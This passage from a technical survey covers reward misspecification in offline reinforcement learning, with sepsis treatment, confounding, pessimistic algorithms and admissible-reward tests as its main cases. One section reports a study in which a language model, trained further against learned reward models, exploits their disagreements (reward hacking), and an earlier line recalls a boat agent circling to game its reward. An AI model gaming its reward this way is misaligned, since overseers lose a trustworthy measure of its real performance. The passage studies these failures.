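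Learned simulators have the same weakness. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still get one crucial transition wrong, which a policy can then learn to visit repeatedly. They measure the damage as the gap between a policy's real and simulated values, with the reward held fixed. If the specified reward may be wrong too, the total error has two parts:

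V̂_spec(π) − V_int(π) = [V̂_spec(π) − V_spec(π)] + [V_spec(π) − V_int(π)]

Here V̂_spec is the estimated value under the specified reward, V_spec is the true value under that reward, and both rewards are in the same units. The first bracket is the value error, which the right additional data would reduce. The second is the reward error, which no amount of data on the policy's behaviour would change.

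A policy that exploits a faulty reward does earn that reward, as when the boat going round in circles outscored human players. If the policy instead exploits a faulty value estimate, it earns less of the specified reward than predicted. A trial run would show which had happened, but with a fixed dataset the designer has to rely on indirect checks.

The simplest check is whether the predicted value is possible under the chosen reward, because a badly chosen reward cannot explain an impossible value. Gottesman and colleagues set the reward at 100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95. Over an average stay of 13 steps, a policy that saved everyone would be worth about 0.95^13 × 100 = 51. The clinicians, whose patients had a mortality rate of 21%, scored about 30. Some estimates from a learned model reached 70, which would require no deaths and stays of about half the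 usual length.

Another check is to retrain with the same reward but a different random seed, because recommendations that depend on the seed are of very little use to a doctor, whatever the reward. Gottesman and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to group patients into 100 states, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* also found that sepsis policies could change significantly with the random seed.

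Another option is to replace part of the policy. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, estimated the value of their learned policy at 10.8, compared with an observed 9.9 for clinicians. The estimate rose to 12.1 when they used the clinicians' policy for the least and most severely ill patients, for whom their model was less accurate. If the learned policy had been exploiting a flaw in the reward for those patients, using the clinicians' policy for them should have lowered the estimate. The increase is instead weak evidence of value errors, because another estimator gave almost the same value to every combination of the two policies.

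### When clinicians knew more than the data

A confounder affects both the treatment and the outcome. Hidden confounding occurs when clinicians act on information that is missing from the data. In an invented example, 2,000 patients have identical charts, but half of them look frail at the bedside. Doctors treat most of the frail patients and few of the others.

| Patients | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
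|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Robust | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

Treatment lowers the death rate in both groups. Overall, 30% of these patients would die if nobody received treatment and 22.5% if everybody did. But in the charts, 36.5% of treated patients died, compared with 14% of untreated ones, so a learner trained only on the charts withholds treatment.

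The reward in this example is survival, which is what the designer wants, and there are 1,000 records of each action, so coverage is good. More data of the same kind would not help. Pessimism would not help either, because it would penalize both actions equally. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* acknowledges that its own pessimistic algorithm, which reduces overestimation of poorly supported actions, cannot remove bias in how doctors selected patients for treatment. Importance sampling also fails, because it would assume that every patient had a 50% chance of treatment, when the true chance was 90% or 10%.

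Riachi and colleagues describe an experiment by Oberst and Sontag that shows the effect in a sepsis simulator. The data came from 1,000 simulated patients treated under a nearly optimal policy. Oberst and Sontag hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, then trained a new policy. Three off-policy evaluation methods gave this policy a high value, but it performed poorly in the simulator. In one case it stopped treating a patient whose glucose was dangerously low because the other vital signs were normal. When nothing was hidden, weighted importance sampling on new patients came closer to the policy's true value. The model-based estimate was still too high, which suggests that value errors were also present.

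Confounding can also corrupt a reward that an algorithm derives from old data. Potential-based shaping, described earlier, rewards an agent for moving to states with higher potential, and a natural choice of potential is the best achievable value of each state. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives the example of a robot learning to walk down a hallway. The step size needed to stay stable varies at random, and the demonstrators could see this size but the robot cannot.

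| Source of the potential | Unstable | Stable | Bonus for becoming stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| True best values for the robot | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Records of a competent demonstrator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Records of an incompetent demonstrator | −23 | −42 | −19 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 9.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |

Ordinary estimates from the records give the robot either no reason to become stable or a large penalty for doing so. Li and colleagues instead calculate an upper bound. For each action, they use the recorded results for the share of cases in which the demonstrator took that action and assume the best possible result for the rest. If there are several datasets, they use the lowest bound. In this example, the potentials are too high, but the difference between them is exactly right.

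In small simulated worlds with hidden wind, these bounds helped agents find safe routes, while potentials based on ordinary estimates usually slowed learning. But these agents were learning online. Optimistic bounds encourage an agent to try actions, and experience then corrects its mistakes. A purely offline learner gets no such correction, so the method is useful for preparing a reward for later online learning but does not remove confounding from a policy learned only from recorded data.

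### Rewards for treating sepsis

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors have to decide how much intravenous fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Most of the studies discussed here use the MIMIC-III hospital data, divide each stay into four-hour steps and allow five dose levels for each treatment, which makes 25 possible actions.

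The best-known system is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It sorts patients into 750 states, and its reward is 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and −100 otherwise. This reward is close to what patients want, but because it comes only at the end, it is hard to tell which decisions mattered.

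*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) uses shaped rewards to provide more frequent feedback. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) gives the values for a reward of this kind, which pays 15 for survival and −15 for death, plus a smaller amount at each step:

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × ΔSOFA − 2 tanh(Δlactate)

SOFA is a score for organ failure, and high lactate is a sign that cells are short of oxygen. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A one-unit increase in lactate lowers the reward by 1.52, about 12 times as much as a one-point increase in SOFA.

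Riachi and colleagues point out that these step rewards are not potential-based, so they can change which policy is best. In the lactate term, for example, tanh flattens out, so a sudden rise of two units subtracts 1.93 from the reward, while two separate falls of one unit add 3.05 in total. If a patient's lactate rises sharply and then slowly returns to its starting level, the policy gains 1.12. Doctors would not want to reward that pattern, even if a policy limited to fluids and vasopressors could seldom produce it.

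*medR* (2026) uses a language model to design a potential function Φ and sets the reward to γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) − λC(a), where C(a) penalizes treatment. Over a whole stay, the potential terms depend only on the first and last states, while the treatment penalty accumulates, so the weight λ determines how readily the policy withholds drugs.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* and argued for more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood-pressure targets, and that improving short-term measurements can worsen long-term survival. This is a good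 argument for using survival as the reward, but it does not make the policy's estimated survival benefit more reliable.

### Explaining odd recommendations

Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. A flawed severity score in the reward could be one cause, since Riachi and colleagues report that a policy trained on the SOFA-based reward recommended lower doses for severely ill patients. It cannot be the only cause, because Gottesman and colleagues rewarded only survival.

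They blame poor coverage. Nearly all of the sickest patients received aggressive treatment, and many died anyway. The data contain almost no equally sick patients who went untreated, so the algorithm prefers no treatment because it has almost no record of how such patients fare without it.

Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, found a second cause, a form of confounding. If a state contains both sicker and healthier patients, the healthier ones receive less treatment and survive more often, so the algorithm recommends less treatment for everyone in that state. The chart may show how sick each patient is, but the algorithm loses that information when it groups patients into states. They regrouped the patients using the measurements most closely related to treatment and outcome. Patients with and without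 septic shock in the same state then had more similar vasopressor doses, although some differences remained.

Adding a reward term for reducing the predicted risk of death lowered the average recommended amount of fluid from 485 to 419 mL per four hours, and the share of clinicians' actions that the policy rejected fell from 69.9% to 64.0%. The reward clearly influences the recommendations, but here the added term reduced fluid use further and did not correct a bias against treatment.

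Giving no drugs at all can even appear to be the best policy. Gottesman and colleagues got this result with one form of weighted importance sampling, and Jeter and colleagues found that a zero-drug policy usually scored higher than clinicians. The evaluation is confounded because only patients who never received either treatment keep a non-zero weight, and they are healthier than average. Komorowski and colleagues give the same explanation and add that the AI Clinician cannot be exploiting this bias, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. This is a fair defence of the policy, but in making it they concede that the evaluation method can rank a dangerous policy first.

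They also report that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians took the action the AI Clinician recommends. The recommended actions had therefore been tried in those states, but that still leaves little data on sequences of decisions that follow the policy. If clinicians agreed with the policy 5% of the time at each step, only one record in 8,000 would match it for three steps in a row.

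The AI Clinician's own recommendations are harder to explain. It would have given vasopressors 30% of the time, compared with 17% for doctors, and it recommended less fluid than doctors gave. Confounding by severity could explain the lower fluid doses, because sicker patients receive more fluid and die more often. But the same bias should have lowered vasopressor use, so it does not explain the increase well. Earlier vasopressors may help, as some clinical research suggests, or the policy may be exploiting errors in the value estimates, and the records alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

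Some intensive-care studies now report an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain a result. *ABC’S of AI* discusses a 2025 study of more than 14,000 patients that projected lower mortality (odds ratio 0.81) if a learned policy chose when to start vasopressin, a drug that raises blood pressure. It gives 1.46 as an example of an E-value, meaning that a hidden factor associated with both vasopressin use and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 could account for the apparent benefit.

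A high E-value does not rule out confounding, as Rhee (2026) shows in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* with data on 44,894 stroke patients. One learned policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37. The reward was based mainly on disability after three months, which depends heavily on how ill the patient was on arrival. When Rhee subtracted the outcomes predicted from pre-treatment information, the gain shrank to 0.0025 and was not statistically significant.

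Subtracting an amount fixed at admission should not change the difference between two policies, because both start with the same patients. Most of the apparent gain therefore probably came from a failure to adjust for severity. But Rhee's second reward also dropped separate terms for death and good recovery, which may explain part of the change.

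## Why offline learning sometimes behaves well under a wrong reward

A program that learns only from old records cannot find out that its reward is wrong, but it can still behave well. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the recorded rewards in standard datasets before training. One version set every reward to zero, another used random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of the true reward.

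One of the datasets comes from hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to move forward quickly without falling over. Copying the recorded actions gave a score of 53, on a scale where 100 is about expert level. An offline algorithm called ATAC scored 85 with the true reward and 91 to 94 with the wrong rewards.

The reversed reward should have been especially harmful. The true reward gives the robot 1 for every step on which it is upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. With the sign reversed, a robot that could experiment freely would score higher by falling over at once or by hopping backwards.

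### Staying inside the data

Li and colleagues trace these results to pessimism, which gives low scores to actions the data covers poorly. Because an action's value includes the rewards that follow it, even an action with thousands of records scores low if it tends to lead to situations the data does not cover. The algorithm therefore favours behaviour that can continue for a long time without leaving the data, a tendency Li and colleagues call a survival instinct. The reward only affects the choice among the options that remain.

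To state this precisely, let c(s,a) be 1 if the data contain no record of action a in state s, and 0 if they do. Let V_c(π) be the discounted total of c under policy π. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem, even though nobody wrote the constraint into it:

maximise V_spec(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Since c is never negative, the constraint means that the policy never leaves the data.

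The proof uses the fact that pessimistic algorithms find a policy that does nearly as well as possible under every reward that matches the specified reward inside the data, including rewards that are very low outside it. One such reward is R_spec(s,a) − λc(s,a), which subtracts λ for each step outside the data. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the values of two policies can differ by at most 200, so a penalty above 200 outweighs anything a policy could gain from that step onwards.

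Behaviour cloning involves no such planning, so it may copy a common action that leads out of the data a few steps later.

### The key and the lava

A small grid world shows the difference. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key while avoiding lava. It earns 1 for reaching the key, loses 1 for touching the lava and loses 0.01 for any other step before it has the key. Li and colleagues recorded 500 episodes. In 100 identical episodes, the agent takes the best route to the key. In the other 400, which are also identical to each other, it touches the lava. The recording stops when the agent touches the lava. If the agent reaches the key, it stays there and the recording continues through step 20.

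Behaviour cloning copied the majority and scored −1.19. A pessimistic algorithm scored 0.92, the best possible result, whether the rewards in the data were true, zero, random or reversed.

To see why, suppose that the agent touches the lava on its third step and that the algorithm assigns a value of −10 to whatever follows an interrupted recording. The table shows the total value of each route.

| Reward in the data | Key | Lava, without the −10 | Lava, with the −10 |
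|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0.92 | −1.02 | −11.02 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Random (average) | 10 | 1.5 | −8.5 |
| Reversed | −0.92 | 1.02 | −8.98 |

The route to the key scores highest in every row because it is the only route that stays inside the data for all 20 steps and so avoids the −10 penalty for leaving it. Without that penalty, the agent would go into the lava under the reversed reward.

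This depends on the recordings stopping when the agent touched the lava. If they had continued for the full 20 steps, the data would cover both routes. The lava route would then be worth 1.19 under the reversed reward, and the algorithm would choose it.

### Positive data bias

Staying inside the data helps only if the behaviour there is good. Li and colleagues call this condition positive data bias and define it for a whole set of rewards that the designer might specify. A dataset is 1/ε-positively biased for that set if, for every δ ≥ 0,

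max over R_spec in the set, max over π in Π(δ), of [V_int(π*) − V_int(π)] ≤ ε + O(δ)

Here Π(δ) contains the policies that approximately solve the constrained problem, meaning that their specified value is at most δ below the best and V_c(π) is at most δ. The quantity in square brackets is the regret, so ε is roughly the most the designer can lose by specifying a reward from the set. A smaller ε means a stronger bias, and if ε is zero the bias is infinite.

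In the ventilator example, suppose the intended penalty for a reintubation is 15, but the designer might set it anywhere from 5 to 15. Suppose also that early weaning and usual practice are the only two policies. If the records contain both, a penalty of 5 leads to early weaning and a regret of 1, so ε = 1. If they contain only usual practice, ε = 0 and the designer's error does no harm.

Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because the only way to stay within the data is to act optimally. Data from a poor policy can also have a positive bias, as in the grid world, if better behaviour produces longer records. Li and colleagues call this a length bias. It can arise when a supervisor stops a robot before an accident, because bad attempts then end early.

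Their main theorem assumes that the data cover an optimal policy. If the data are also 1/ε-positively biased and the algorithm is pessimistic enough, then with high probability the learned policy π̂ satisfies

V_int(π*) − V_int(π̂) ≤ ε + O(ι)

for any reward in the set. The error ι shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows and the algorithm becomes more pessimistic. The theorem also limits the chance that the policy reaches a state outside the data. If every recorded state is safe and some policy can remain among them, the learned policy will therefore probably be safe too, whatever its reward.

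Li and colleagues tested this second guarantee on 16 simulated tasks by deleting all unsafe transitions and then training ordinary pessimistic algorithms with the true reward. ATAC kept within the safety limit on nine tasks, while the best specialised algorithm for each task did so on seven. But on the four tasks that involved moving in a circle, ATAC's safety cost was between 2.8 and 6 times the limit, so deleting unsafe records does not guarantee safe behaviour in practice. The theory does not account for the difficulty of finding a policy that stays inside the data.

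### Where the effect appears

Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms across all their tests, including those with wrong rewards. They proved that two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, are pessimistic in the required sense. The other three were IQL and CQL, which are popular with practitioners, and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from past sequences without explicitly maximising a reward.

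Fifteen of the datasets come from D4RL, a standard benchmark, and cover three simulated robots. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data come from the many policies that preceded it in training. "Medium-expert" data mix medium and expert behaviour. The table gives average scores for ATAC on seven of the datasets.

| Dataset | Recorded behaviour | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
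|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker, medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
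| Halfcheetah, expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

The effect is clearest on the medium data for hopper. A record ends when the robot falls, and its score is almost proportional to its length. The recorded robots stayed up for 457 steps on average. ATAC's policies lasted for more than 997 steps out of a maximum of 1,000 under every wrong reward, compared with 808 under the true one.

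The medium-replay data contain more varied behaviour, so more policies can stay within the data, and some of them perform badly. ATAC still did better than behaviour cloning with each wrong reward, but its hopper score with the reversed reward was less than half of its score with the true reward.

Episodes in halfcheetah, a two-legged running task, never end early, so every record lasts 1,000 steps and the data have no length bias. On the medium data, training with the wrong rewards worked about as well as cloning. On the medium-expert data, it did worse than the average recorded behaviour, because a policy can stay within the data with mediocre running just as well as with expert running. On the expert data, every reward led to scores above 92, as the theory predicts for data from a nearly optimal policy.

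The decision transformer scored between 78 and 81 on halfcheetah's medium-expert data with all four rewards. Li and colleagues suggest that it seems more robust because it does not explicitly maximise the reward and is therefore insensitive to it. With the true reward, it scored about 13 points less than ATAC.

The other 15 datasets come from Meta-World, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm. Each dataset contains 110 attempts by a scripted policy, 100 of them with added noise. On the task of inserting a peg, cloning succeeded 58% of the time. ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero rewards and 92% with reversed ones. ATAC did less well on some other tasks, such as bin picking, where it succeeded 41% of the time with the true reward and 37% with the reversed one, compared with 72% for cloning.

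### Information in the way records end

Li and colleagues left some information about the task in the data when they changed the rewards. For hopper and walker, they deleted the moment of falling from the data with wrong rewards. Otherwise an algorithm could treat lying on the ground as a permanent state inside the data, and falling would count as survival. Deleting the falls is reasonable if a designer can recognise them, but it requires knowing that falling is bad.

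To check the effect of this change, they deleted the falls but kept the true reward. ATAC's score on medium hopper data hardly changed, but on data from a random hopper policy it rose from 5.6 to 18.8, close to the 22.6 it reached with zero rewards. Most of the zero reward's apparent advantage on the random data therefore came from deleting the falls.

The same check shows that the missing falls are enough to explain CQL's collapse on medium walker data. CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero rewards. But it scored only 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were gone, so the collapse doesn't show that CQL is very sensitive to the reward.

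In the Meta-World data, the way an episode ended showed whether the robot had succeeded. Li and colleagues added a signal that ended an episode when the robot reached its goal, and the algorithms treated the goal as a place where the robot could stay forever. Failed episodes timed out after 500 steps. In the original environment, every episode lasts 500 steps, and Li and colleagues say that such data generally have no positive bias.

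They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by testing policies in the simulator and scoring them on the true task. For ATAC on medium hopper data, the best value of the setting that controls pessimism was 100 with zero rewards and 1 with reversed ones. A hospital could not tune an algorithm this way without trying the policies on patients. The experiments therefore show that offline learning can sometimes find a good policy under a wrong reward, but they don't show how to choose the right setting with only offline data.

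### Wrong rewards as a control

If an algorithm succeeds on a dataset with a meaningless reward, its success with a real one says little about the quality of that reward. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, had already found that trivial rewards were enough on many offline benchmarks. Li and colleagues recommend training on wrong rewards as a control, and they use the results to estimate a dataset's positive bias:

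estimated bias = J* / max{J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_reversed), 0}

Each J is the true return of a policy trained on the reward in its subscript, and J* is an estimate of the best possible return. If the best score is taken as 100, the estimated bias is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 11.8, for the medium hopper data and 100/(100 − 41.0), or about 1.7, for the medium-expert halfcheetah data. If all three policies reach the best score, the denominator is zero and the estimate is infinite.

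The estimate is useful for checking benchmarks, but the designer has to run the policies in the real environment or a good simulator to measure their true returns. The estimate also covers only three wrong rewards, while the definition of positive bias takes the worst case over a set of rewards. The reversed reward isn't always the most harmful of the three. On halfcheetah's medium-replay data, ATAC scored 40.3 with the reversed reward and 31.1 with random rewards.

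A low estimate can also mean either that wrong rewards hurt performance or that the policies were poor under every reward. On random halfcheetah data, ATAC scored 2.2 with the true reward and with every wrong one. The reward made no difference, but the estimated bias is only 1.02 because all the policies performed poorly. Comparing the wrong-reward scores with both the true-reward score and the best possible score distinguishes the two causes.

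In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) used the control to select datasets on which the reward matters. They recorded everything an online learner did while it improved from failure to moderate success. The next table compares success rates on their data and on Li and colleagues' data for two tasks where both groups used IQL.

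| Task | Data | True reward | Zero | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | Li and colleagues | 93% | 84% | 52% |
| Opening a drawer | Choi and colleagues | 100% | 26% | 0% |
| Closing a box | Li and colleagues | 58% | 54% | 23% |
| Closing a box | Choi and colleagues | 93% | 1% | 0% |

The two groups' set-ups may differ in other ways, such as how episodes end, but the algorithm and the tasks are the same. Including some expert data did not restore the effect either. Choi and colleagues also built a dataset for a box-closing task. An expert policy for that task produced 100 of the 600 trajectories, and most of the rest were random or half-random. IQL succeeded 65% of the time with the true reward and less than 4% of the time with zero rewards.

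### The limits of double robustness

Li and colleagues describe offline reinforcement learning as doubly robust, meaning that it can find a nearly optimal policy if either the reward is correct or the data have a positive bias. Both cases assume that the data cover an optimal policy. Without that coverage, learning can fail even with the true reward, as when ATAC scored 2.2 on random halfcheetah data.

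Adding data can remove the protection against a wrong reward. Halfcheetah's medium-expert dataset contains much better behaviour than its medium dataset, and ATAC's score with the true reward rises from 51.2 on the medium data to 91.5 on the medium-expert data. With the reversed reward, the score is about 41 on both. The algorithm can learn better behaviour from the extra data, but only a good reward leads it to do so. Li and colleagues conclude that a diverse dataset can do harm when no good reward is available, although researchers usually regard diversity as an advantage.

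The survival instinct therefore protects against rewards that would lead a policy away from the behavior in the data. It does not help when the data contain two practices, such as early weaning and usual practice in the ventilator example, and the reward gives the wrong one a higher score.

Data can also be biased against what the designer wants, and Li and colleagues warn that learning may then fail even with a correct reward. Suppose a hospital has rarely offered an effective treatment to one group of patients. A pessimistic algorithm then lowers its estimate of the treatment's value for that group, even if the reward values every patient's survival equally. Li and colleagues add that changing the reward does not easily correct such social biases.

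Hospital records pose a further problem because they end both when patients recover and when they die. An algorithm that treated every ending as leaving the data would favour long stays in intensive care, while one that treated every ending as a permanent state inside the data would count death as survival. The designer would have to mark recovery and death differently, which already amounts to a simple reward for keeping patients alive.

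### Conservative training before online training

Li and colleagues' theorem applies to a policy trained only on a fixed dataset. Developers often then continue training a language model on its own new answers. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that a cautious start makes this further training less safe.

They first trained three versions of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model, on recorded comparisons between answers. They used direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely without training a separate reward model. A coefficient β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the three versions used low, medium and high values of β.

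Each version then practised on school mathematics problems. Its reward was the average score from three smaller models, which had learned to rate answers from the same collection of comparisons. The researchers also measured the share of correct final answers, which served as the true reward but played no part in training. They divided each reward by its starting size and subtracted the true one from the learned one:

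gap(t) = R_learned(t)/|R_learned(0)| − R_true(t)/|R_true(0)|

Their measure of damage from reward hacking is the total area under this curve where the gap is positive.

| β in offline training | Damage in online training | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative version had more than four times as much damage as the least conservative one. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training narrows the range of answers a model gives, and that the model then exploits regions where the reward models disagree. They recommend a moderate β rather than the largest possible one.

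Their measurements support only part of this explanation. Disagreement among the reward models did increase with β. But the randomness of the answers was almost identical in all three versions before online training, at 0.81 to 0.82, and it rose slightly in the most conservative version during online training. The paper's mathematics is also inconsistent about randomness. One proposition has it falling as β rises, while the proof in the appendix derives the reverse. The most conservative version's answers were also the closest to the reward models' training data, where one would expect the reward models to be more reliable.

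The damage figures are fragile too. The gap was negative for most of the training, and the measure ignores negative values. For the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million. The formula divides by the starting reward, so the gap can reach such values when that reward is close to zero. The paper gives one damage figure for each of three settings, without error bars, and three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order one time in six.

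During online training, Sahoo and colleagues penalised each model for moving away from its offline version, with a penalty also proportional to β. The extra damage at high β could therefore come from the online penalty instead of the conservative start. Separating the two would require online runs with the same penalty for all three versions.

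## Restricting the reward to what past behaviour and the data can support

Pessimism can keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, but it does not correct a wrong reward. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use the records to test the reward. They argue that if a reward leads to behaviour far from that of competent experts, the designer may have intended the difference but more likely left out an important constraint. They look for rewards whose best policies perform much as the experts did and have values that the existing data can confirm.

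### Planning for the worst plausible reward

The comparison with experts comes from Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*. They assume that the expert is nearly optimal under the intended reward, which is a weighted sum of known features. They then keep every weight vector w under which the expert falls at most ε short of the best policy:

w·μ_E ≥ w·μ − ε for every achievable μ

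Here μ_E is the vector of the expert's feature expectations. Huang and colleagues call the resulting set the consistent reward polytope. Their agent chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights in this set.

They illustrate the idea with two routes and two possible rewards. The expert takes the top route, which earns 100 under one reward and 70 under the other, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. If ε is 25, both rewards are consistent with the expert's choice, because the top route earns only 20 less than the bottom route under the second reward. A method that tries to match the expert under every reward returns the top route and may earn only 70. A method that plans for the worst case returns the bottom route and is certain to earn 90.

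In one experiment, the expert crossed a small grid with four kinds of terrain, and the agent then had to cross a larger grid that also contained a fifth. The demonstrations contain no information about the fifth terrain, so the set includes rewards that penalise it heavily. Across 100 runs, the worst-case policy avoided it completely.

Such caution can make an agent miss rewards. In another experiment, the agent balanced a pole on a cart, and the track had two marked zones with rewards unknown to the agent. It lost 2 points per step in one zone and gained 2 per step in the other. When the only expert was one who avoided the harmful zone, the agent kept out of both. It moved into the good zone only after Huang and colleagues added an expert who had worked with that zone.

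Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, warn that a car planning only for unlikely bad cases might never merge onto a busy highway. Their method balances the average value against the average over the worst cases. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, plan for the average reward in a bounded part of the set of rewards consistent with the observed behaviour, partly because the worst case is generally hard to compute.

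The strictness of a fixed tolerance ε also depends on the scale of the reward. Dividing every weight by 100 divides the expert's shortfall by 100, so any reward passes once its weights are small enough. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of requiring the expert to earn a certain share of the best possible value, and the later method uses a similar comparison.

### Two tests for a proposed reward

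Prasad and colleagues do not plan for the worst reward. They start from the designer's own proposal and check it against two conditions. The first is consistency:

1/Δc ≤ w·μ_b / w·μ ≤ Δc

Here μ_b is the average of the discounted features in the records, μ is the corresponding average for the best policy under the weights w, and Δc is a tolerance of at least 1.

The researchers want to let the learned policy's value be somewhat above or below the experts'. But if the solver is exact, no policy has a higher value under w than the one it returns, so w·μ is at least w·μ_b. The ratio of the experts' value to the learned policy's therefore never exceeds 1, and the upper limit has no effect. The constraint then only requires the experts' value to be at least 1/Δc of the best possible value. The upper limit can matter only when training misses the best policy or the data underestimate its value,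 in which case it reveals a fault in the solver or the estimate.

A two-sided test would make sense if the designer knew that the experts were imperfect. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, allow for the experts' shortfall to lie between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. A positive L rules out rewards that make the experts look better than they are.

In the earlier driving example, suppose all the recorded drivers follow the patient policy, with feature expectations (60, 2), and the only alternative is the pushy policy, with (80, 20). The intended weights on speed and tailgating are (1, −2).

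| Weights | Patient | Pushy | Patient value ÷ best value | Smallest Δc that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 56 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (1, −1) | 58 | 60 | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| (1, −0.5) | 59 | 70 | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| (1, 0) | 60 | 80 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

With Δc = 1.1, the test rejects the last two rewards. It accepts (1, −1), even though a learner with this reward becomes a pushy driver and has a regret of 16 under the intended weights.

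The ratio makes sense only if values are positive, so Prasad and colleagues add a constant to the reward (14 in one task). In a task that never ends, this leaves the ranking of policies unchanged but makes the test easier to pass. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra 1 per step adds 100 to every value. The ratio for (1, −0.5) then becomes 159/170, or 0.94, and the reward passes. A value of Δc is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the constant.

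The other condition is evaluability, which requires the records to give a reasonably precise estimate of the new policy's value. The researchers estimate μ by importance sampling and calculate an error margin for each feature. They then form a cautious version, μ_lb, by subtracting the margin from features with positive weights and adding it to features with negative weights. The reward passes if

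w·μ_lb ≥ (1 − Δe) w·μ

Leaving aside a small term that they absorb into Δe, the margin for a feature works out at

s √(2 ln(2/δ) / N)

where N is the number of records, δ is the accepted chance of error and s is the standard deviation of the feature's weighted totals across records. For δ = 0.05 this is about 2.7s/√N. A policy unlike the recorded one gives a few records very large weights, which makes s large.

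The weights (1, −1) passed the consistency test. If the margins for the pushy policy are 30 for speed and 10 for tailgating, its cautious value is (80 − 30) − (20 + 10) = 20, compared with an estimate of 60. With Δe = 0.4, the cautious value would need to be at least 36, so the reward fails the second test. If a few of the recorded drivers had been pushy, the margins might be only 8 and 3. The cautious value would then be 49, and the wrong reward would pass both tests. Prasad and colleagues call a reward that passes both tests admissible.

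### Finding the nearest admissible reward

Each of infinitely many policies may add a constraint on the weights, so the admissible set cannot be written out in full. Both groups instead use a separation oracle, a procedure that either accepts a proposed weight vector or returns an inequality that the vector violates but every acceptable vector should satisfy. Prasad and colleagues' version trains a policy on the proposed weights, estimates μ and μ_lb, and checks the conditions one by one.

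With Δc = 1.1 and the weights (1, −0.5), it would return w·(μ − 1.1μ_b) ≤ 0. In the driving example this is

14w₁ + 17.8w₂ ≤ 0

so if the weight on speed stays at 1, the penalty for tailgating has to be at least 0.79.

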